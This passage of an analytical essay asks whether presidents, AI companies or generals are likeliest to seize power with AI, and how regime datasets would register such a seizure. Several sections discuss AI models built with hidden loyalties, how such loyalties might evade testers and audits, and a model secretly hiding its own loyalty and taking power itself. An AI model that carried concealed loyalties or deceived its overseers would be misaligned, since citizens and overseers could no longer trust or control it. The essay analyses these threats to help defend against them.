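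The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this reasonable. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court also held that Anthropic's way of training Claude could itself constrain the military, even if the company could not touch the model after delivery.

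None of this shows that anyone wanted systems loyal to one person. The Pentagon asked for lawful uses, and it had respectable reasons to object to a supplier's veto. A veto would let an AI company's managers, whom voters did not choose, limit how an elected government directs the armed forces. It could also leave a commander unsure whether his equipment will work.

But the dispute exposes a weakness in the proposed defence. A military system could stop a self-coup only by refusing some orders from the top, and the Pentagon and the appeals court treated the possibility of refusal as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling may let the government act against domestic suppliers whose usage limits conflict with its needs.

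Forethought's researchers had put some hope in contracts between AI companies and governments, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But in 2026 the Pentagon could go to another supplier instead. A rival weakens a company's refusal only if it offers looser terms, though a buyer with several suppliers to choose from can look for one that does. A single dispute over US military purchases cannot show how police forces or other governments would behave.

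Requiring AI systems to obey the law would not prevent every such seizure either. It would have stopped Fujimori's tanks in April 1992, but probably not Evo Morales or Bukele, whose constitutional courts approved their new terms. Davidson and Filan discussed training systems to follow what a supreme court would decide if its judges acted in good faith. That would help against judges who openly joined a coup, but somebody would still have to define good faith, and a leader who had appointed the judges would want to do so himself.

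### Acting openly and acting in secret

A company that wanted to seize power through its AI products would have to hide a loyalty to itself in them. Davidson told Filan that employees or outside testers might notice something odd, training records might survive, and somebody might invent a better test years later and apply it to a stored copy of the model. The company could not be sure that it had hidden the loyalty successfully until late in the process. A president, by contrast, could act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step.

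In many countries that claim would be easy to make, because the head of state formally commands the armed forces. Davidson thought programming military robots to follow the president's instructions might be legal under present US law. He believed this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which limits a president's control of the army, but its drafters did not provide for an army of robots, and he was not confident that the text would forbid one.

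Secret loyalties are also technically harder. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that the models then available lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme on somebody's behalf, but that later models might soon have them. Forethought's researchers expect hidden loyalties to become easier to insert once AI systems can do AI research, because fewer people will be involved. Stronger AI should also improve detection, so it is unclear how long the company's disadvantage will last.

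Filan raised another deterrent, which is that a company able to train a model to hide one loyalty has reason to fear that the model is hiding another, and that a coup would put the AI in power instead of the company. Davidson answered that the company could run better tests than outsiders and might trust the results. A president who is wrong about the loyalty of his AI systems faces the same danger, but he does not have to train them to deceive anyone.

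When a leader acts openly, opponents can see what is happening and organise against it, as they did against many attempts to evade term limits. But the command rules of a weapons system are technical, and a leader can defend each purchase as a response to a foreign threat. Legislators could therefore wait too long to resist, like the dictator's allies in Svolik's model.

A sitting leader can also use AI to entrench himself legally, which companies and generals cannot do. Forethought's researchers observe that governments often have legal powers they do not fully use because they employ too few people. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce tax rules or licensing laws selectively against opponents, and expand surveillance. AI could also replace officials in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. If governments got their revenue from taxing AI companies instead of citizens,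 leaders would have less reason to keep citizens content, as in some states that depend on oil revenue.

### Autocracies

Davidson told Filan that countries such as China and Russia were at very large risk of what he calls an executive coup, because their rulers had already completed half or more of the steps. They could use their existing power to deploy loyal AI systems throughout the state. He conceded that this might look like cementing the existing system rather than a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the result as a dictator whose automated army and police follow orders with total loyalty and can put down any uprising.

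Machines that obeyed only the ruler would permanently end his allies' threat of revolt. Allies who understood this would have a strong motive to act before the machines arrived, and generals in charge of buying the machines could delay them or keep control of them for themselves. A ruler who still fears his generals is therefore less secure than the comparison with Xi or Putin suggests.

Rulers without an AI industry would have to buy AI systems abroad, and a supplier could refuse to sell them or build limits into them. Davidson thought this would mainly gain time, since he expected China to develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that want it.

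### What companies have by default

AI companies have the most capable systems before anyone else. Forethought's researchers note that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on a demanding test of scientific knowledge, and rising costs may reduce the number of competitors further. A head of state would have to intervene in a company's work to get exclusive access.

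Anthropic exercised this kind of control in 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to its own staff and selected organisations, many of which were to use it to repair their defences. The company had good reason to be cautious, but it alone decided who would receive a capability that mattered to national security.

Some writers think that a large enough lead in AI would make existing offices irrelevant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controlled a superintelligent system could subvert any political or military authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that a leading company might build an automated force from nothing. Both works cite Davidson and his colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. Their claim also depends on a far larger advantage than any company has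 shown.

Companies have rarely staged coups. Davidson mentioned American firms that did so in poor countries, including a fruit company that arranged a military coup, but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its weapons on its own government. He said this was because weapons need soldiers to use them, soldiers are committed to the law, and governments buy from several manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI company could become the only supplier.

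A company would still face two obstacles. First, an army would use hundreds of specialised systems in complicated combinations, and the company would have to keep hidden control of them despite their separate designs and security reviews. Second, governments could have suppliers check one another. Davidson suggested that two companies could examine each other's models for secret loyalties, or that one company's system could control a robot while another's could shut it down.

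These obstacles do much less to restrain a president. He can require all AI systems to obey him, however many companies build them, and two models that openly follow his orders will not stop each other. Competition between suppliers protects a country against its AI companies, but the Anthropic dispute suggests that it can also help a leader overcome a company's refusal.

Banerjee and Aarne rank possible attackers differently, but they are asking who might secretly tamper with an AI model, which is a different question. They consider states the most likely to try and company insiders moderately likely. By states they mainly mean foreign adversaries of the United States, so their ranking is of little use for judging sitting leaders. They also warn that company executives are less constrained than other insiders because executives can override security controls and explain unusual access as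 a business need.

### Officers, and leaders who work with companies

Officers have a much longer record of seizing power than companies do, and AI could remove a general's greatest difficulty, which is winning over other officers without being betrayed. But he would have to make the AI systems obey him instead of the president. That would be illegal in most countries, so he would have to do it secretly, as a company would. Davidson thought the people who buy the systems and set up their software would be better placed to do this than the commanders who use them.

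| | Sitting leader | Company executives | Senior officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | Must buy or demand it | Have it by default | Depend on what the state buys |
| Authority over the armed forces | Usually formal commander | None | Limited to their own commands |
| Loyalty they would need | Singular, which can be open | Secret | Usually secret |
| Main obstacle | Public opposition | Discovery | Discovery and rival officers |
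| Precedents | Many self-coups | A few coups in weak foreign states | Hundreds of coups |

Forethought's researchers recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Several officers could each command a small group of machines, or large groups could require approval from several people. Under either arrangement, a coup would again depend on people who might refuse to take part. This would restrain both presidents and generals, as long as the president could not quickly replace the officers with his own supporters.

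A leader and a company could act together, although the table treats the three as rivals. The company would supply the AI systems and the leader would supply legal authority, so neither would face its main obstacle alone. A company executive who wanted power might find it safer to help a president stay in office than to replace him. If the president stayed, it would be a self-coup regardless of who had built the AI systems.

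Such a partnership would be easiest if a government combined its country's leading AI companies into a single project. Forethought's researchers warn that a single project would concentrate access to AI, remove the competitors who could check for secret loyalties, and leave the army dependent on one source of AI. Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed central project could still be safer than present arrangements, which do little to constrain companies or what a president can demand of them, but he preferred several strictly regulated projects.

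### Whether the record of self-coups carries over

Davidson relies on an observation much like Chin and Wright's about democratic breakdown since the Cold War. He said that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have recently looked much less secure against their own leaders. This supports the view that elected leaders often want more power and that their office gives them ways to get it, and AI changes neither fact.

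The historical record is less useful for comparing leaders with companies. No company has seized power in a major state, but none has been able to field a force without human soldiers, so the lack of past cases is weak evidence about a time when one could. Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his private army towards Moscow in 2023 and then gave up. He had thousands of armed men, and no AI company has a comparable force.

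In autocracies, the record points to military officers, rather than the sitting leader, as the likeliest to seize power. Outside democracies, Zhu Qi's figures include about seven ordinary coups for every autocoup, partly because a dictator with no term limit has little need of an autocoup. The ratio still suggests that rivals have been dangerous to rulers who depended on them, and it gives no reason to expect that a ruler will always get loyal AI before his rivals do.

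Past success rates would also be misleading if AI improved leaders' chances, because more leaders would try. In the earlier example of ten presidents who act only if their chance of success exceeds 60 percent, four tried and on average 3.2 succeeded. If loyal machines added 20 percentage points to each president's chance, up to a maximum of 100 percent, six would try and on average 5.2 would succeed. The success rate would rise only from 80 to 87 percent, but the number of successful self-coups would rise by more than 60 percent. The same reasoning applies to generals if they controlled the machines.

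### The answer by type of country

In an autocracy whose ruler has already subdued his allies, the sitting leader is clearly the person most likely to seize power with AI. China and Russia are the main examples. The ruler can buy AI systems, set their rules and punish anyone who objects. He would mostly be making his existing position permanent, so there may be no observable attempt.

The contest between ruler and officers is much closer where a dictator still depends on his generals, as in military governments and divided ruling parties. Officers have a better historical record of seizing power and may run the machines from day to day, while the ruler has the formal right to decide whom the machines obey. Whoever first controls a sizeable force of loyal machines would have a large advantage over the other.

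When an elected leader controls the legislature and the courts, the leader is again the most likely person to seize power with AI. Bukele's El Salvador is a current example. His officials could adopt AI through ordinary legislation, and judges chosen by his party would review that legislation. A small country would depend on foreign AI suppliers, whose terms might be one of the few remaining restraints.

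A seizure of power with AI is less likely in an established democracy without leading AI companies. If one happened, it would most likely come from the head of government, who has legal authority that no domestic company or officer can match. A prime minister would find this harder than a president, since parliament can dismiss a prime minister before the AI systems are delivered. The remaining danger from companies would be foreign software with a hidden loyalty.

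The question is hardest to answer for the United States, which has both a powerful presidency and the companies that build the most capable AI. A president seems somewhat more likely than a company executive to seize power there, because he can act openly, command the armed forces and play suppliers against one another, as the Pentagon did in 2026. That judgement would change if one company gained a long lead, automated its own research and became the army's main supplier of AI. A president would then depend on a company whose systems his officials could not properly inspect, and the executive who controlled those systems could be the greater danger.

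## Which data could register an AI-enabled self-coup

A president who has replaced wavering soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him may never have to close a parliament, because rivals who know the systems will obey him have little reason to defy him. Leader-exit data would not record the takeover, since he stays in office. He may also commit no illegal act that compilers of self-coup lists could date. Researchers would have to look for changes in the institutions around him, using measures that are updated whether or not a leader loses office.

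### Yearly scores for courts and legislatures

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, publishes the most detailed annual indices. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), its data cover more than 600 attributes of democracy for 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, with contributions from over 4,200 experts. For most questions, an expert places a country on a short scale, often from 0 to 4. A statistical model then turns the answers into scores and estimates how uncertain they are.

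Two of the indices cover the institutions that leaders attack in self-coups. The index of judicial constraints combines ratings of whether the government respects the constitution, whether it complies with court rulings and whether judges are independent. The index of legislative constraints combines ratings of how far parliament, opposition parties and bodies such as an ombudsman or a comptroller general can question and investigate the executive. Both indices run from 0 to 1.

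Some of the questions behind the legislative index are hypothetical. Experts judge how likely parliament would be to investigate if the executive broke the law, and how likely an outside body such as a prosecutor would be to. A president who fills the audit office with loyalists can therefore lower his country's score before he breaks any law.

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) brings these scores together with the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), which covers elections, free expression and freedom of association. If E is the EDI and L is the average of judicial constraints, legislative constraints and an index of equality before the law, then

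LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

Such scores can change quickly while the leader stays in office, as happened in the United States. According to Nord and colleagues, the country's score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years, while the electoral parts of the index held steady. Leader-exit data for the same year show a president in the first year of his term.

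### When a decline counts as an episode

Small yearly changes in such scores may be noise. V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) data are meant to identify sustained changes. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set thresholds that V-Dem still used in 2026, with small adjustments to the method. An episode of decline can begin when a country's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five, or if more than five years pass without another fall of 0.01. Users can change any of these numbers in the V-Dem Institute program that builds the data, *Get episodes of regime transformation (ERT)*.

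Cambodia joined the list in March 2026, ten years after the start date of its decline. Nord and colleagues give 2015 as the last year before the decline, so the first fall of at least 0.01 came in 2016, and they describe the yearly changes since then as marginal. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score fell by exactly 0.01 every year. The total would have been 0.09 by 2024, too little to count, and would have reached 0.10 with the score for 2025. Croatia also joined the list in March 2026, although its last year before the decline was 2012.

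Steep declines show up sooner. The last year before the American decline was 2023, and the United States joined the list in the same edition. There is still a delay because the scores come out once a year. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the episodes data, updated them on 18 March 2026 with values up to 2025 and expects the next update in March 2027. The effect of something a leader did in January 2026 will therefore take about fourteen months to appear in the data.

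A patient leader could stay under the thresholds. A country whose score fell by 0.009 a year for twenty years would lose 0.18 without beginning an episode. The same would happen to a country whose score fell by 0.09, held steady for six years and then fell by another 0.09. V-Dem publishes a watchlist of countries close to the threshold, which reduces the problem for readers who check it.

A more serious gap for self-coups is that the episodes are based only on the EDI, which doesn't measure judicial or legislative constraints. For example, a country might have an EDI of 0.8 and scores of 0.9 for judicial constraints, legislative constraints and equality before the law. If its president halved both constraint scores but left elections and the press alone, L would drop from 0.9 to 0.6 and the LDI from 0.72 to 0.54. The EDI would stay at 0.8, so no episode would begin.

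An analyst also cannot tell from a fall in the scores whether the incumbent or someone else caused it. Peru has been in an episode of decline since 2021, but Nord and colleagues say this is not a case of executive aggrandizement and cite an argument that the legislature is responsible. Peru has had seven presidents since the decline began, only one of them directly elected to the post.

### Datasets of regimes and of personal rule

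The Historical Regimes Data record when and how regimes ended. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) defines a regime as the formal or informal rules that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, so a regime can end while its leader stays in office. The data cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories from 1789 to 2016, with dates exact to the day where the evidence allows. They sort the ways a regime can end into 14 categories, one of which is the self-coup. An example is Prussia in December 1848, when the king dissolved the elected assembly and imposed his own constitution. Over the whole period, self-coups ended more regimes than civil wars did, but fewer than popular uprisings did.

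Gradual change is harder to code, as Italy shows. The king lawfully asked Benito Mussolini to form a government on 29 October 1922, and at first Mussolini governed under the old constitutional rules. In November 1923 a new electoral law promised a majority of seats to the largest party, even if it won only a quarter of the vote. Djuve and colleagues treat the months between as a short transitional regime and date the Fascist regime from the electoral law. They could do this because they knew what happened later, whereas a coder in 1923 would have seen a coalition government and an electoral reform.

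The count of regimes also depends heavily on how large a change must be to mark a new regime. For the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes, while a dataset by the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz has 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. Their dataset has one regime in Iran from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide those years at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister and left the Shah in place with far more power. Their lower threshold is better for studying entrenchment, but they admit that self-coups are hard to tell from other changes that a ruler directs.

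Geddes, Wright and Frantz also built an index of personal rule, which comes closer than any other measure to capturing what loyal AI systems would change. For each year of a dictatorship from 1946 to 2010, coders answered eight questions. Several ask whether the dictator personally controls the security services, has created paramilitary units loyal to himself, decides military promotions, and purges officers without a fair trial. The others cover appointments to high office and his control of the ruling party. The answers combine into a score from 0 to 1.

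The index ends in 2010, so it misses Xi Jinping's rule. It also covers only autocracies, so it includes an elected president only once its coders judge that he has become a dictator. Peru enters in 1992, after Fujimori closed Congress, so the index cannot show how much control over the army he had gained before then.

### Whether to trust the experts

All of these sources depend on people's judgement, and some political scientists doubt the judgement behind the annual indices. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that need less interpretation, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. They considered whether expert scores differed from these facts because experts were biased, for instance by a general belief that democracy is in trouble, or because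 leaders had turned to subtler methods that election results miss. They conceded that a major decline might be happening entirely in ways that only subjective judgement can detect, but thought the existing evidence did not justify the claim.

V-Dem's researchers have since tested their own experts for that bias. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of them, about a fifth of those who coded in 2024. Of those surveyed, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. To test whether this pessimism affected how the experts saw their own countries, the researchers asked about half of them the question about the world first. On a scale from 0 (democracy in the expert's country has declined substantially) to 1 (it has improved substantially), this group averaged 0.31 and the others 0.35. The difference could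 easily be chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.02.

As a check, the same experts also rated trends in restaurant quality. Those who had first thought about the state of the world's democracy were gloomier about restaurants as well (0.63 against 0.71), a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from a general mood. It could also mean that the mood affected the answers about democracy too, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

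The other test used the actual scores that experts gave between 2012 and 2023. An expert's view of democracy in their own country predicted those scores better than the same expert's view of democracy in the world, with coefficients of 0.16 and 0.09 respectively on the variables that make up the LDI. Differences between countries mattered far more than either view.

This evidence makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a modest one. The test changed the order of two questions, which is a weak treatment for experts who have read about democratic decline for years. The experts volunteered, and V-Dem's own scholars ran the test, though Little and Meng commented on the design.

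Other scholars have tried to narrow the gap between the two kinds of measure. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose mapping observable facts onto the experts' scores. Defenders of expert coding argue that apparently objective facts also require hidden decisions, such as who counts as the incumbent. Deciding who was Russia's incumbent after Putin became prime minister in 2008 is one example. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) distinguishes three aspects of objectivity that the debate had conflated. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng replied to their critics that they had wanted to provoke a debate about better measurement, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

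Whether democracy is declining worldwide is still disputed in 2026. V-Dem continues to report a decline, with 44 countries affected in 2025, and relies on the same kind of expert scores. The dispute matters much more when a leader takes control of the state's AI systems than when a president closes a parliament, which anyone can see. In the AI case, the election results and other public facts that Little and Meng prefer would be the last to change. Experts would have to judge an arrangement they could not see, and many would already have read warnings about that danger, which could influence their scores.

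### Five cases in three kinds of data

The table shows how each kind of data treats five cases. Archigos ends in 2015, so its entries for China, Tunisia and South Korea show how its rules would code those cases if the dataset were extended.

| Case | Leader-exit data | Self-coup lists | Annual indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 1992 | Regular exit in November 2000, more than eight years later | Cameron counts it from April 1992, Zhu Qi from 1993 | Polity drops from 8 to −4 in April 1992 |
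| Russia 2008 | Regular exit in May 2008, or none, depending on the coder | Only Zhu Qi's | No sharp fall to be expected from a lawful change of office |
| China 2018 | No exit | Fits Zhu Qi's definition and Baturo and Tolstrup's | Almost no room to fall |
| Tunisia 2021 | No exit | On Chin and Wright's | V-Dem's largest one-year fall comes in 2022 |
| South Korea 2024 | Regular exit in April 2025, four months later | On Chin and Wright's within weeks, as a failure | Lower V-Dem category for 2024, but no new episode |

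Self-coup lists work best when the leader breaks the law in public. They give an exact date, and they can record the event quickly if the compilers are already at work. They include Russia and China only if their definition covers lawful extensions of a leader's time in office, and the lists that use such definitions end in 2019 and 2023.

The annual indices have the opposite weakness. They work well for Peru and Tunisia, where the institutions changed a great deal, but Tunisia's steepest fall came in 2022, the year after Kais Saied froze parliament. That date is defensible because he dissolved parliament and replaced the constitution that year, but the army had already chosen a side by then. Nord and colleagues count only six one-year falls on the LDI since 2000 that were larger than the American one of 2025. Five followed military coups, and the sixth was Tunisia's.

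The annual data record South Korea's failed attempt inconsistently. V-Dem classified the country as an electoral democracy for 2024 and returned it to the higher category of liberal democracy for 2025. But the episodes data now date the end of South Korea's earlier decline to 2023, the year before Yoon declared martial law, which implies that the EDI for 2024 did not fall by even 0.01. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but the attempt lasted six hours and hardly altered the year's institutions, so the episodes data do not show it.

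More years of EDI data would not solve the problem in China's case. An episode requires a fall of 0.10 on the EDI, which is impossible for a country that scores below 0.10, and China was already close to that level when it abolished the presidential term limit. The scores reflect how few limits there were on the party's power over its subjects, but they cannot show that power passing from the party's leaders to one man. The index of personal rule could have shown this if it had continued past 2010.

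### A lawful replacement, year by year

In an invented democracy, the president may serve only one six-year term. In his first year, parliament passes a modernisation law that lets ministries use AI systems for their work and places those systems under the president's office. This is legal and saves money. The table shows what he does with the law.

| Year | What happens | What could register it |
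|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament puts the state's AI systems under the president's office | Nothing |
| 2 | The systems replace most auditors and prosecutors | V-Dem's ratings of outside oversight, if experts notice |
| 3–4 | They replace most of the riot police and the capital's garrison | The index of personal rule, if it covered democracies |
| 5 | The tax office pursues opposition broadcasters and donors, always on legal grounds | V-Dem's ratings of the media and of free association |
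| 6 | The president ignores a court ruling that he must leave office | Self-coup lists and the judicial index |

By the end of the fourth year nobody can stop the president, but the only data series with a real chance of having changed is the rating of oversight bodies, and the change would be published in March of year 3 at the earliest. Experts rate whether an auditor or prosecutor would act against the executive, so an expert who knew that the president's office instructed the new systems should give a lower rating. Many experts would not know this, and they might reasonably suppose that an automated auditor is harder to bully than a human one.

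Another V-Dem rating, in which experts judge whether public officials apply the law rigorously and impartially, could even improve. It has worsened in 21 of the 44 countries now in decline, but software that treats every tax return alike and takes no bribes would look like progress in years 2 to 4. The president would lose nothing by allowing it, because he could change the software's instructions whenever he wanted.

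The scores start to fall in year 5, when harassment of the media and parties lowers the EDI, and an episode could begin. If the total decline reached 0.10 in year 6, the episode would appear in the data in March of year 7. V-Dem would back-date its start to year 5, the first year in which the leader used the systems against opponents, so the episode would leave out the years in which he acquired them.

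Compilers of self-coup lists would first have an illegal act to date in the sixth year, and they would count it as a success. Coders following Djuve and colleagues could also date the regime's end to that year, or treat years 1 to 6 as a transition, as they did with Italy. The breakdown of democracy would take longer to confirm in the episodes data. Under the rule that Edgell and colleagues describe, a democracy that becomes an electoral autocracy must either hold a national election as an autocracy or remain autocratic for five years. The change would count at once only if the president abolished multiparty elections. The case would not appear in leader-exit data until his death or removal.

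Without the court's ruling in year 6, the data would register even less. Judges who expect the garrison to obey the president may find a reason to let him run again. He would then comply with every judgment, as Bukele did, and the compilers of self-coup lists would have no event to add. Experts might lower their ratings of the judges' independence, but they would have seen only a court ruling for the government.

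### What nobody yet records

The decisive facts in the invented case are whom the AI systems obey and who could stop them. No widely used dataset on regimes or coups records these facts. The table lists five proposed indicators that would, along with the existing source that comes closest to each.

| Proposed indicator | Closest existing source | What that source lacks |
|---|---|---|
| How many people must agree before armed AI systems act, and whether the leader appoints them all | The security questions in the index of personal rule | Democracies, and every year after 2010 |
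| Who can retrain a system or change its instructions after delivery | Court records of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon | Any other country or supplier |
| Who, apart from the leader, can switch the systems off | None in public | Everything |
| How many suppliers the army, police and oversight bodies use, and on what terms | Government contract notices and the Carnegie Endowment's 2019 index of AI surveillance suppliers | The terms of use, and most military systems |
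| Whether a body that the leader cannot dismiss tests the systems | V-Dem's ratings of outside oversight | Any question about AI |

V-Dem also asks experts which groups a regime relies on to stay in power, meaning those whose withdrawal of support would make it much more likely to fall. This question could be adapted. If soldiers and civil servants dropped off that list while the regime remained secure, something would have replaced them. The answers would not show whether AI was the replacement, but they measure the regime's dependence on these groups, which AI removes.

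The number of AI suppliers would mislead on its own, because a president can require all of them to build systems that follow his orders. A country with six such suppliers would look safer than a country with one supplier whose systems refused unlawful orders, but would be in more danger from its leader. A dataset would therefore need to record the terms each supplier works under as well as the number of suppliers.

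A single figure could summarise the first three indicators. This figure, also a proposal, is the smallest number of people whose cooperation the leader needs to use force against another institution. In the example of the ten commanders, the president needed six units and their six commanders. If machines that obey him ran three of those units, he would need only three commanders. If they ran all six, he would need no commanders, only the technicians who keep the machines working, and the figure should include them. If this number were falling, a country would be losing the protection that stopped Castillo and Yoon, even if its courts, newspapers and elections looked the same as before.

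Such a figure would be hard to collect. Governments keep the command arrangements of their weapons secret, and in its case against Anthropic the Pentagon treated a system's capacity to refuse as a security risk, so governments have little reason to publish how their systems respond to an unlawful order. The dispute between Little and Meng and V-Dem would also recur. Anybody can count contracts and signatures, but a leader can add a second signatory who always signs, and whether that person would ever refuse is a matter of judgement.

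Part of the record could be dated events, which do not have to wait for an annual survey. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends event data for tracking erosion and resistance on the ground, but warns that events are hard to add up for comparisons between countries. Researchers could log every law, regulation or published contract that changes who may instruct, alter or shut down a state's AI systems. This too is a proposal, and the log would miss whatever a government kept secret. In the invented case, the log would have had an entry in the first year, when parliament passed the modernisation law, five years before any list of self-coups would have included the case.
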